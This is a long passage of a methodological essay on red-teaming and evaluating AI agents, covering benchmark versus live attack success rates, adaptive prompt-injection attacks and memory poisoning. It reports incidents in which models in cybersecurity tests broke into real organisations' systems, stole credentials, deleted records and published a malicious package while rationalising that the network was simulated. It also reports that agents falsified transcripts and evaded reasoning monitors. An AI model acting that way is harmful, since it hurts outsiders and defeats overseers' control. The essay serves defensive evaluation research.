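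If the number leaks in 23 of 45 indirect sessions and 9 of 45 direct ones, the difference is 31 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent interval from 12 to 50, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.004. The team should also compare the versions within each scenario. If the indirect version leaks more often in 11 scenarios, less often in 1 and equally often in 3, a sign test on the 12 that differ gives a p-value of 0.006. But the same totals could come from 5 scenarios with large differences and 10 with none, in which case the sign test would give 0.06. The team could then reasonably conclude that indirect requests work on some mailboxes, but it would have weaker evidence about mailboxes in general. The team should preregister the comparison by scenario as its main analysis.

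If the indirect request causes more leaks than the direct one, the reason would still be unclear, because the indirect request both asks for a whole email and avoids mentioning the sensitive number. A third version could ask for the whole email and mention that it contains a Social Security number. If leaks then fall to the level of the direct version, the mention is probably what makes the agent refuse, and a warning attached to sensitive emails might help. If they don't, the agent may be treating a request to share an email as routine, whatever the email contains. Testing the effect of the deadline would require a separate pair of versions, one with the deadline and one without, that end in the same request.

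### When the model is gone

Jarvis ran on Kimi K2.5, whose weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) are public. Anyone who saves the weights and the right version of OpenClaw can run this experiment years from now. Doug and Mira ran on a proprietary Claude model, so researchers can repeat their cases only while Anthropic offers that model.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) says, it deactivated and encrypted the model that drove the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. There are obvious safety reasons for this, but it means that outsiders can't test any explanation of the attack on the model itself. They have to rely on the records, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated.

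With a good archive, other researchers can still recount the results, apply a different state check to the saved files, or replay the recorded commands to confirm that they cause the recorded damage. They can also give a newer model the exact text that the old one received just before the harmful step and see what it does. This tests whether the newer model makes the same mistake, but it can't show why the old one made it.

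Running the whole matched pair on a successor has the same limitation, but it can show whether a mistake persists. Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on their replications, and it caused no harm in 5 of the replications that at least four of the earlier models had failed. The comparison was incomplete because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in the hazard version of 30 replications and a setup error removed 15 more. On the remaining 63, the harm rate was 12 percent, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the earlier models. The filter may have removed the most dangerous cases or just the ones that looked most like attacks, so the result can't be extended to all 108 replications.

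A team that finds an important failure in a commercial model should therefore run the matched pair soon, because the provider may withdraw the model and nobody could then add a missing control. The team should run enough sessions to estimate both rates and keep the full records.

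## Why live results and benchmark results differ

Once a team has built a matched pair and a state check, anyone can run them on another model, so they work as a small benchmark. Wang and colleagues released their replications in this form. Benchmark results often differ widely from live results, which limits how well a company can use such a benchmark to predict how its agent will fare against live attackers. The results can differ because the agent behaves differently in the two settings or because the two percentages measure different things.

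### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues call their two conditions for comparing success rates conceptual coherence (comparable estimands) and measurement validity (valid measurements of those estimands). To state an estimand exactly, they use a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

- a success criterion, which settles whether a response counts as harmful
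- a distribution of goals, which gives the share of attacks that aim at each kind of harm
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, information and resources

A benchmark and a live exercise could give different attack success rates for the same agent just because they have different mixes of attacker goals. Suppose attackers succeed in 10 percent of attempts to steal a user's mail and 2 percent of attempts to delete it. If 60 percent of attacks aim at theft and the rest at deletion, the overall success rate is 6.8 percent. If only 40 percent aim at theft, it is 5.2 percent. Ordinary threat models usually don't specify how often attackers pursue each goal.

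The estimand also depends on how many tries the attacker gets at each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. On one of Meta's Llama 2 models, the newer method had a success rate of 89 percent and the older one 31 percent. But the newer method generated 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for judging. The older method generated only one answer. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98 percent. The newer method could therefore have had a much higher success rate without making any single answer more likely to be harmful.

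They also sent plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers very random. At least one try worked for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best one had a success rate of 88 percent on the same model, with about as many tries but a different judge. Repeated tries may explain much of the success that seemed to come from sophisticated methods.

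Even when a live exercise and a benchmark are meant to estimate the same quantity, either may fail to measure it. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps, so a helpful answer to an innocent question could count as a safety failure. Errors in judging the responses can also distort the comparison.

Studies of agents also differ in which stage of an attack they count as "success." *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found papers that count an attack as successful once a malicious record enters the agent's memory, even if the agent never acts on it. A success rate measured this way isn't comparable with the share of attackers who got Maria's mail.

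### A benchmark made of attacks that worked

After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They reran these attacks on the 13 competition models and two others, using only 2,449 for models that can't process images. Success rates were much higher than in the competition.

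| Model | Attempts in the competition | Benchmark reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2, with extended reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | did not take part | 16% |

The highest attack success rate on the benchmark was 53 percent, for Qwen3 VL 235B. Rates were higher on the benchmark than in the competition because of how the attacks were selected, not because the models had become weaker. The benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, while the competition rate includes every attempt.

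Suppose attackers send an agent 1,000 different attacks, of which 10 work half the time and 990 never work. About 5 succeed, so the live rate is 0.5 percent. If the team keeps those 5 and reruns them on the same agent, the expected rate is 50 percent. In general, if *p* is an attack's chance of success and varies from one attack to another:

expected rerun rate = average of *p*² / average of *p*

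This formula also helps explain why some attacks failed when the team reran them on the model they had originally broken. An attack that works half the time can succeed once, enter the benchmark, and then fail when rerun. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of these reruns succeeded. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had had the same 0.5 percent chance of success, almost none of its reruns would have succeeded. A few fairly reliable attacks therefore caused most of its failures in the competition.

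A model's benchmark score depends on which models the attacks originally succeeded against. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Opus 4.5, and most came from successes against weaker models. Opus 4.5 failed about 67 times in the reruns, and at least 22 of those failures were on the 44 attacks that had beaten it before. Without those 44 attacks, its failure rate would have been 1.7 percent or less.

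Agent Red Teaming (ART), the benchmark that Gray Swan built from its 2025 challenge, was more evenly balanced. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* says the team applied a stricter judge and kept up to five attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, the maximum was 4,840 attacks. The benchmark has 4,700, so most models must have supplied nearly their full share.

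Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the competition by a large margin, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse in the benchmark. Part of the reason may be that Gemini was especially weak when it operated a computer through its screen, where 16.2 percent of attack attempts succeeded. The benchmark includes at most nine attacks per scenario, which reduces the influence of a scenario in which hundreds of attacks worked. Live attackers could also tailor their attacks to Gemini, while most of the benchmark consists of attacks on other models. Both rankings can be right, because the competition measured how easily people found attacks on each model and the benchmark measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked.

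The benchmark also allowed a test of a model that no competitor had attacked. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the comparison slightly favours it because none of the attacks were chosen for having succeeded against it. At most 369 of them (nine for each of 41 scenarios) came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on that model again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded against it about 36 percent of the time, more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is therefore clearly better at resisting these attacks, though people trying to break it might find others that work.

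Attacks tended to transfer in only one direction. Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Those that broke Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 challenge showed a similar pattern, and CAISI lists one-way transfer among the Arena's main findings.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is selection, since an attack that beats the strongest model is probably strong in general, whether or not the models share a particular flaw. Participants also adapted successful attacks from one model for use on others, which may have made transfer look easier. Under either explanation, attacks collected from weak models are a poor test of a strong one. Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect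 score on a benchmark made only from attacks on Qwen3 VL, although people had broken Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker sees how a defence responds and changes the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 percent for most of the 12. The researchers attacked three of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads.

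| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted data | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

The automated attackers repeatedly proposed new wording, scored the result and used the scores to choose what to try next. Knowing how a defence works also helped. MELON, another of the 12, detects injections by comparing the agent's actions on two runs. The attack on it succeeded 76 percent of the time without this knowledge and 95 percent with it.

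The two columns of percentages aren't comparable by the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues, because an adaptive attacker gets many tries at each goal and a fixed attack gets one. The gap can't show how much more dangerous a single adaptive attempt is. But it refutes the claim that these defences stop a determined attacker, because a determined attacker can try many times.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison of people with software. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The human attacks came from a competition with over 500 participants, so their advantage may have come from the number of people as well as their ingenuity. Nasr and colleagues reasonably conclude that automated attacks can't yet replace people.

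Live attackers sometimes succeed less often than a benchmark's automated attacks. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that puts the success rate below 0.05 percent. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 17.8 percent of single tries against the same model when it operated a computer through its screen.

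The two tests used the same model but differed in almost everything else. Irarrázaval's agent had explicit instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email, and people averaged only three attempts each. Willison calls the result surprising but warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. Only leaks counted as failures in the challenge. Google also suspended the agent's account because so many emails arrived, which would be a failure for an owner who depends on the mailbox.

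### Memory, other people and ordinary hazards

*MemoryDojo* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure indirect injection within a single session. However, an agent with a memory can carry an attacker's instructions into later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested this on OpenClaw and another framework, Hermes. For every class of attack on both frameworks, some instructions stored in one session affected a later one without further action by the attacker. Hermes was considerably more vulnerable, partly because it loads stored memories into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves them only when the agent calls a search tool.

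Those persistence rates count only attacks that had already placed an instruction in memory, so they don't measure how likely a new attack is to succeed from start to finish. They do show that a test can miss attacks like the one through Ash's "constitution" if it resets the agent too soon. To catch such attacks, *MemHarmBench* (2026) removes the original attack and then checks whether the agent still follows the planted rule in later sessions.

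There is less evidence about the effect of involving several people or agents. Wang and colleagues found statistical support for 7 of their 9 replications with several agents, while 11 of 12 prompt-injection replications didn't reproduce in the main runs. This fits Microsoft's warning about testing agents in isolation. But the two groups of replications differ in their tasks and hazards as well as in the number of agents. To measure the effect of other agents being present, a team would have to give the same agent the same request twice, once alone and once among other agents.

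Benchmarks made only of attacks leave out accidents. In the replications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, but it caused harm in 26 percent of the sessions without an attacker. A company that tested only for injection could have concluded that its agent was safe and then lost a database. The test may also understate Sonnet's vulnerability to injection, because the injections were fixed and some came from published exploits that developers had time to learn about. Sonnet was less resistant to another kind of attack, causing harm in 62 percent of sessions with a malicious or altered tool.

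### The same model in different frameworks

A benchmark often runs a model in a simple framework that nobody uses for real work. *GreyZone* (2026) warns that findings from such settings may not carry over to deployed applications. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0 percent of the time in the OpenClaw framework and 48.6 percent in the Nanobot framework. The most effective attack route was a malicious skill (an add-on that gives an agent instructions for a task) in OpenClaw and email in Nanobot.

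*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) ran the same model on identical files in two coding products. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 detected the attack in all 10 runs in Anthropic's Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. In another, Claude Sonnet detected the attack in every run in Copilot CLI and in none in Claude Code. The paper attributes these differences to the products' safeguards. Claude Code pauses before it runs a command, while Copilot CLI's system prompt emphasises security. Neither product was safer against every attack, so testing a model in one wouldn't have shown how it would do in the other.

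A framework can have a small effect on average but a large effect on a particular model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a preregistered test of six models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored answers. Two of the three frameworks changed the average safety score by less than 2 percentage points. The third, which splits a question among several calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. On questions that tested whether models tell users what they want to hear, the third framework lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

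Much of the change may have come from the questions, because the third framework often removed the multiple-choice options before passing a question on. Gringras found that changing from multiple-choice to open questions can shift a safety score by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats also need different scoring methods, so the shift doesn't mean the model became more or less safe. Gringras tested answers to questions, not actions taken through tools, but a company could misread an agent's score in the same way if its framework changes a test without anyone noticing.

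To check whether their simple framework gives realistic results, Wang and colleagues ran ten replications of destructive actions, three times each, in OpenAI's Codex CLI and in Claude Code with the approval prompts turned off.

| Product and model | Harm in the product | Harm in the simple framework |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

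All six harmful sessions in the products came from one replication, in which the agent copies placeholders for photos stored in the cloud and then deletes the originals. The simple framework produced the same harm in all six of its sessions. The results differed only in the Replit replication, where Sonnet made a single deletion in the simple framework.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because most of the agreement comes from sessions without harm. For each product, the other nine replications produced no harm in 27 sessions, which is compatible with a harm rate as high as 10 percent. The check also didn't cover prompt injection, where the pause in Claude Code or the wording of a system prompt might matter more. Replications in which the models cause harm about half the time would be a better test, because they would make a difference between frameworks easier to see.

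### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because it expects someone to check, or behave badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24 percent of episodes with such a sign were unsafe, compared with 39 percent of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or scenarios with an obvious danger may both look more like tests and be easier to handle safely. In one episode, a model wrote that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, then decided that it was probably supposed to pour a liquid, and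 poured it.

Giving a model the same request with and without a sign that it is a test can separate the effect of the model's suspicion that it is being tested from the effect of the scenario. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models, 24 of which could recognise tests better than chance. Describing a request as hypothetical lowered the rate of firm refusals by 5.8 percentage points. In a separate set of 140 comparisons, changes in framing had a significant effect in 21, compared with about 7 expected by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

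Nayan and colleagues argue that test results overstate how safely models behave after release. But their own results suggest that presenting benchmark requests as hypothetical would make models look less safe. Only one of the 15 correlations between their measures of how models recognise and respond to tests was significant. In that one, models that scored higher on a measure of recognition tended to be less resistant to changes in framing. The other pairs showed no clear relationship, so a developer can't use a single awareness score to correct every safety score.

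Live exercises have the same problem to some degree. An agent whose mailbox contains only password requests from strangers has good reason to suspect a test. The days of ordinary use before the two-week exercise should reduce that suspicion. The team could also run some sessions with an obviously artificial mailbox and compare the results.

### The case for benchmarks

A fixed benchmark runs the same tests on every model, but in the Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 60 percent more attempts than Claude Opus 4.5, and different people attacked the two models. Kapoor and colleagues say that their long, realistic tests of agents can't cleanly rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. They credit benchmarks with giving researchers a shared target and want the long tests to complement them.

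Benchmarks are also cheap. Running all the ROGUE-AI replications on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so a developer can afford to do it before every release. The Arena, by comparison, offered $40,000 in prizes and took three weeks.

Repeating the same tests makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an agent fails 100 of the Arena's 2,679 attacks, and after an update it fails 80. If two separate groups of attackers had produced these counts, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). But with identical attacks, the developer might find that 70 worked both times, 30 worked only before the update and 10 worked only after it. If the update made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would be unlikely (p = 0.002). The attacks aren't fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this, but it is still much stronger than the totals alone.

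A bad result on a fixed benchmark can be conclusive. If an agent hands over Maria's mail in response to a well-known attack, nobody needs to hire experts to show that it is vulnerable. A good result is harder to interpret because developers can train a model on the kinds of task a benchmark contains, and sometimes the tests themselves get into the training data. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a comparison of one agent's performance on a fixed set of hacking problems and in live competitions. Removing the 71 cases of memorisation found in that comparison lowered the agent's average success rate by 29 percent.

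Benchmarks can also make an agent look less capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an agent that could do a task but gets stuck on a test meant to keep out bots. In a security benchmark, a similar problem could stop an agent from carrying out an attacker's instructions and make it look safer than it is.

A benchmark's scoring formula can also reward a model that can't tell safe behaviour from unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which tests how well models spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. This is a problem with one benchmark, and a developer can fix it by also scoring how well models recognise safe behaviour.

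### Testing whether a benchmark predicts live results

The most direct way to test whether a benchmark can predict live results is to make the prediction before a live exercise. The Arena's reruns don't provide such a test, because the benchmark and the live rates came from the same attacks. With Gray Swan's repeated competitions, researchers could freeze a benchmark built from one round, use it to rank the agents entered in the next, and publish the ranking before the attacks begin.

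Both tests have to use the same agents, with the same model version, framework, system prompt and filters. The threat models have to match too. If live attackers get 50 tries at stealing mail, the benchmark should measure how often an agent leaks mail within 50 tries. The live exercise should use new scenarios and, as far as possible, new people, with attackers randomly assigned to agents.

Researchers can then measure how well the two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation:

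ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The formula assumes no ties. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose eight agents rank 1 to 8 in the live exercise and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 8, 6, 7 in the benchmark. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/504, or about 0.88.

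With eight agents, the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.98. With 20 agents and the same ρ, it would be about 0.71 to 0.95. Small samples can mislead, as Wang, Han and colleagues found when they compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

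These intervals leave out the uncertainty in each agent's live rank, since different attackers might have produced a different order. The researchers should resample the attackers and scenarios, recalculate the ranking each time, and include the resulting variation in the interval. They should also split the attackers randomly into two halves and compare the two rankings. If these rankings agree poorly, a low correlation with the benchmark may only mean that the live exercise was too small.

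Researchers should also compare the benchmark with a simple baseline that predicts a model's robustness from the company that made it. Dziemian and colleagues found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so someone who knew only the company might have predicted much of the live ranking. A benchmark is useful to a buyer if it predicts the ranking better than this baseline, especially among models from the same company. The researchers should preregister the comparison and avoid choosing mostly very weak and very strong agents, since almost any benchmark can tell those apart.

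Tests that measure similar things may agree to some extent. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. Both tests measure how readily models comply with harmful requests. The interval around the correlation was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and neither test involved live attackers.

One successful prediction wouldn't validate a benchmark permanently. The Arena's organisers give each developer the attacks on its own models, which helps the developer fix weaknesses but also makes it easier to train against the benchmark. If developers train against it, scores on the old attacks could improve while new attackers succeed as often as before. Researchers would need to repeat the test with later models to detect this.

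A benchmark can also rank agents correctly but get their failure rates badly wrong. If every agent fails ten times as often in the live exercise as in the benchmark, ρ can still be 1. That would be enough for choosing between agents, but a company deciding whether to let an agent send email without approval also needs the rates. It should predict a range for each agent's live failure rate and check how often the measured rate falls within it.

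## Containing the exercise and publishing its data

A live exercise often needs working mailboxes, chat accounts and websites, and its agents can use them in ways that harm people who never agreed to take part. This risk is much smaller in a benchmark, which can run on a computer with almost no outside connections.

### When agents reach outsiders

After the two weeks at Northeastern ended, a researcher used the false-owner trick on Ash again. Posing as its owner, she told it that a named man was trying to harm people and asked it to warn everyone it could. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash emailed its full contact list and beyond, and that recipients complained about spam. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a public site, but failed only because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. The messages defamed no real person because the man had the name of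 a biblical villain.

During the exercise, Ash also gave a researcher the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Unlike the invented Danny, some of the people in that mailbox were presumably real. Kapoor and colleagues mention that agents in another project, AI Village, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

### Four tests that entered real systems

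Cybersecurity tests carry a greater risk because the agents are told to break into something. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth.

In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machine. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An outside company, Irregular, built all four tests. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

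| Model | How it reached outsiders | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Kept going after it was unable to abort its task | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Took a security company's credentials from one of the 15 systems that ran the package, and used them |
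| Internal research model | Couldn't reach its target, so scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

Anthropic didn't notice any of this at the time. It began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest of these dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything either. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while preparing files for METR.

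Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four known cases is a useful positive control, but a search that catches only 47 percent of such cases would still find all four one time in twenty.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that view and conceded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

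The evidence for both is strongest in the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated about 1 percent as signs of the real internet. The researchers also restarted the session just before the model committed to the malicious package and added stronger signs that the network was real. These signs raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns with or without them. It abandoned the original upload route only when a line of output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

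These experiments are better evidence than the model's own explanations, though other models graded the results and every rerun included the earlier part of the session. The operational failure is still just as important, since a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents.

Some tests need an open network, however. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in late July, and its *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet, a security news site, counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Agents took these actions in 8 percent of runs without any misconfiguration, which is a good reason to have more than one layer of protection.

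### Limits to set before the agents start

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Most of these practices would suit any live exercise.

By default, the agents should have no internet access except a connection to the model, and staff should verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic also recommends having the model try to escape from its sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. If an exercise needs email, staff can run a private mail server that accepts messages to any address but delivers them only to participants.

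The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left the connection open. A description such as "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may lead a model to conclude that whatever it has reached is fake. But instructions alone are a weak barrier. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90 percent of the time when a reminder to use only the systems named in its task came last, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

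Organisers should check that the agents can complete their ordinary tasks, because an agent that can't reach its target may look for another one. Agents also need a way to give up, which might have prevented the Opus 4.6 incident.

Synthetic personal data should not match a real person's details. When the agent that Kapoor and colleagues tested made up a phone number for Apple, it used one reserved for fiction, so no stranger would get a call. Invented companies should not match real ones either. Internet standards reserve web addresses ending in ".example", and using one would have avoided the name clash in the Opus 4.7 test. Mythos 5 exploited a similar gap, because a document in its test included instructions for staff to install a package that nobody had registered.

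Each agent needs caps on spending, model calls and outgoing messages. Someone with authority to stop the exercise should be on duty whenever agents are running. Mythos 5's package was public for only about an hour, but 15 systems ran it in that time. The stop procedure should cut the network and cancel scheduled jobs, since telling an agent to stop may not work. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept answering because it had no way to block messages.

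Live monitoring should cover network traffic and tool calls as well as the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that monitors that review the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behaviour in all the incidents it tested.

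### Consent and a contact for outsiders

Before participants agree to take part, the team should tell them that it will record their messages, whether it will publish their names, and how long they have to withdraw. Outsiders who receive an agent's email haven't agreed to take part, so an ethics board should review the plan beforehand, including what the agents could do to outsiders if containment fails.

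The ethics statement in *Agents of Chaos* is about the concentration of power over AI and doesn't mention consent or ethics review. The team may have obtained both, but anyone copying the design would need to know how.

If agents can write to outsiders, each message should carry the address of a person who can deal with complaints. The mail server can add this after the message leaves the agent, so the agent doesn't read it and suspect a test. The team should keep a list of every outside system the agents contact. Anthropic notified the organisations three days after identifying the first incidents, but by 30 July there was one it still hadn't reached.

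### What the limits cost in realism

| Limit | What the exercise can no longer measure | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Private network | Harm that spreads through real sites and strangers' systems | Which services were imitations, and how they differed from real ones |
| Synthetic data | How agents treat the records of real people | Any sign that agents or attackers recognised the data as fake |
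| Spending cap | How long a loop or worm would have continued | How many sessions reached the cap, with their lengths given as minimums |
| Live monitor | What would have happened after an interruption | Blocked actions, separately from completed ones |

Suppose a monitor ends 12 of 120 attack sessions early, and 18 of the other 108 end in a takeover. Without the monitor, the takeover rate would have been 15 percent if none of the interrupted attacks had worked and 25 percent if all of them had. The team should publish both figures, because dropping the 12 sessions would give a single rate of 16.7 percent and hide the uncertainty.

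The loss of realism can be harder to measure than this. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 test as a safe simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated that their environment was simulated, which was true in this case. The result can't show how often they would do the same on a real network, and no safe test can fully determine that.

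### Publishing data without helping attackers

Other researchers need the exact text of an attack to repeat it, but criminals could use the same text. The most informative attacks can also be the most dangerous. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, for example, the attacks that beat the most robust model also worked well on all the others. Dziemian and colleagues dealt with this risk by giving different groups different access to the data.

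| Who has access | What they get | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The evaluation code and 95 attacks | How the scoring works, and whether those attacks succeed |
| Anyone, on request | An evaluation on the full benchmark | How a new model scores |
| Participating developers | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models | Whether the judges were right about those attacks |
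| AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI | All the competition data | Every published success rate |

The 95 public attacks, 3.5 percent of the benchmark, worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but on none of the closed models tested. This makes them fairly safe to publish, but it also means that researchers can use them only to check that the code runs, not to check the ranking of the closed models.

AISI and CAISI can recalculate that ranking, but their staff helped write the paper, as did employees of several developers whose models were tested. An independent check would need someone else with full access.

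A public table with one row per attempt, but no attack text, could also help. Each row would list the participant's code, the model, the scenario, the attempt's place in the order and the verdict. Anyone could then recalculate the rates and allow for participants who made thousands of attempts. The table wouldn't include enough information to check the verdicts, so a few outside researchers would need to read a random sample of attacks under a confidentiality agreement. The organisers could also publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld attack, so that others could detect any changes if the collection were later released.

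The Northeastern team published much more of its raw material. Readers of its Discord logs and transcripts can see how an attacker wore an agent down and judge whether the published account is fair. Publishing them was probably a modest risk, because most of the attacks used ordinary persuasion and no special technical knowledge. But readers can't calculate a success rate, or tell whether the redactions in Doug's and Mira's logs removed anything relevant. An outsider could check the redactions by comparing a sample of them with the original logs. Replacing each name with its own code throughout would protect people's identities while still showing who said what.

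Anthropic combined the two approaches by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript and giving METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who could share confidential information. The additional transcripts let METR look for any incidents that the company missed. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

### Telling developers before the public

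In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publish later. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about their result four weeks before publishing it, because others could use the same method to flood the App Store with submissions.

It is often unclear whom to notify about a vulnerability in an agent. The false-owner attack on Ash involved the model, OpenClaw, Discord and the owner's setup. One family of nearly identical attacks in the Arena worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios, so a report to one developer would have left most of the affected models exposed. Dziemian and colleagues described these attacks only in broad terms in their paper and gave the attacks themselves to developers.

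A useful report would include the exact versions and setup, the success rate over fresh runs, and the result of a matched control. The researchers should also propose a publication date rather than wait for a complete fix, which might never come. Further training may make a prompt injection less likely to work without ruling it out. A reasonable compromise is to publish the finding and its success rate on the agreed date, and to withhold the text of the injection for longer if it still works.

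Researchers also take a legal risk, since probing a product may violate its terms of service. Kapoor and colleagues call on developers to offer legal safe harbours, which protect outside evaluators who do necessary safety testing.

### A reporting checklist

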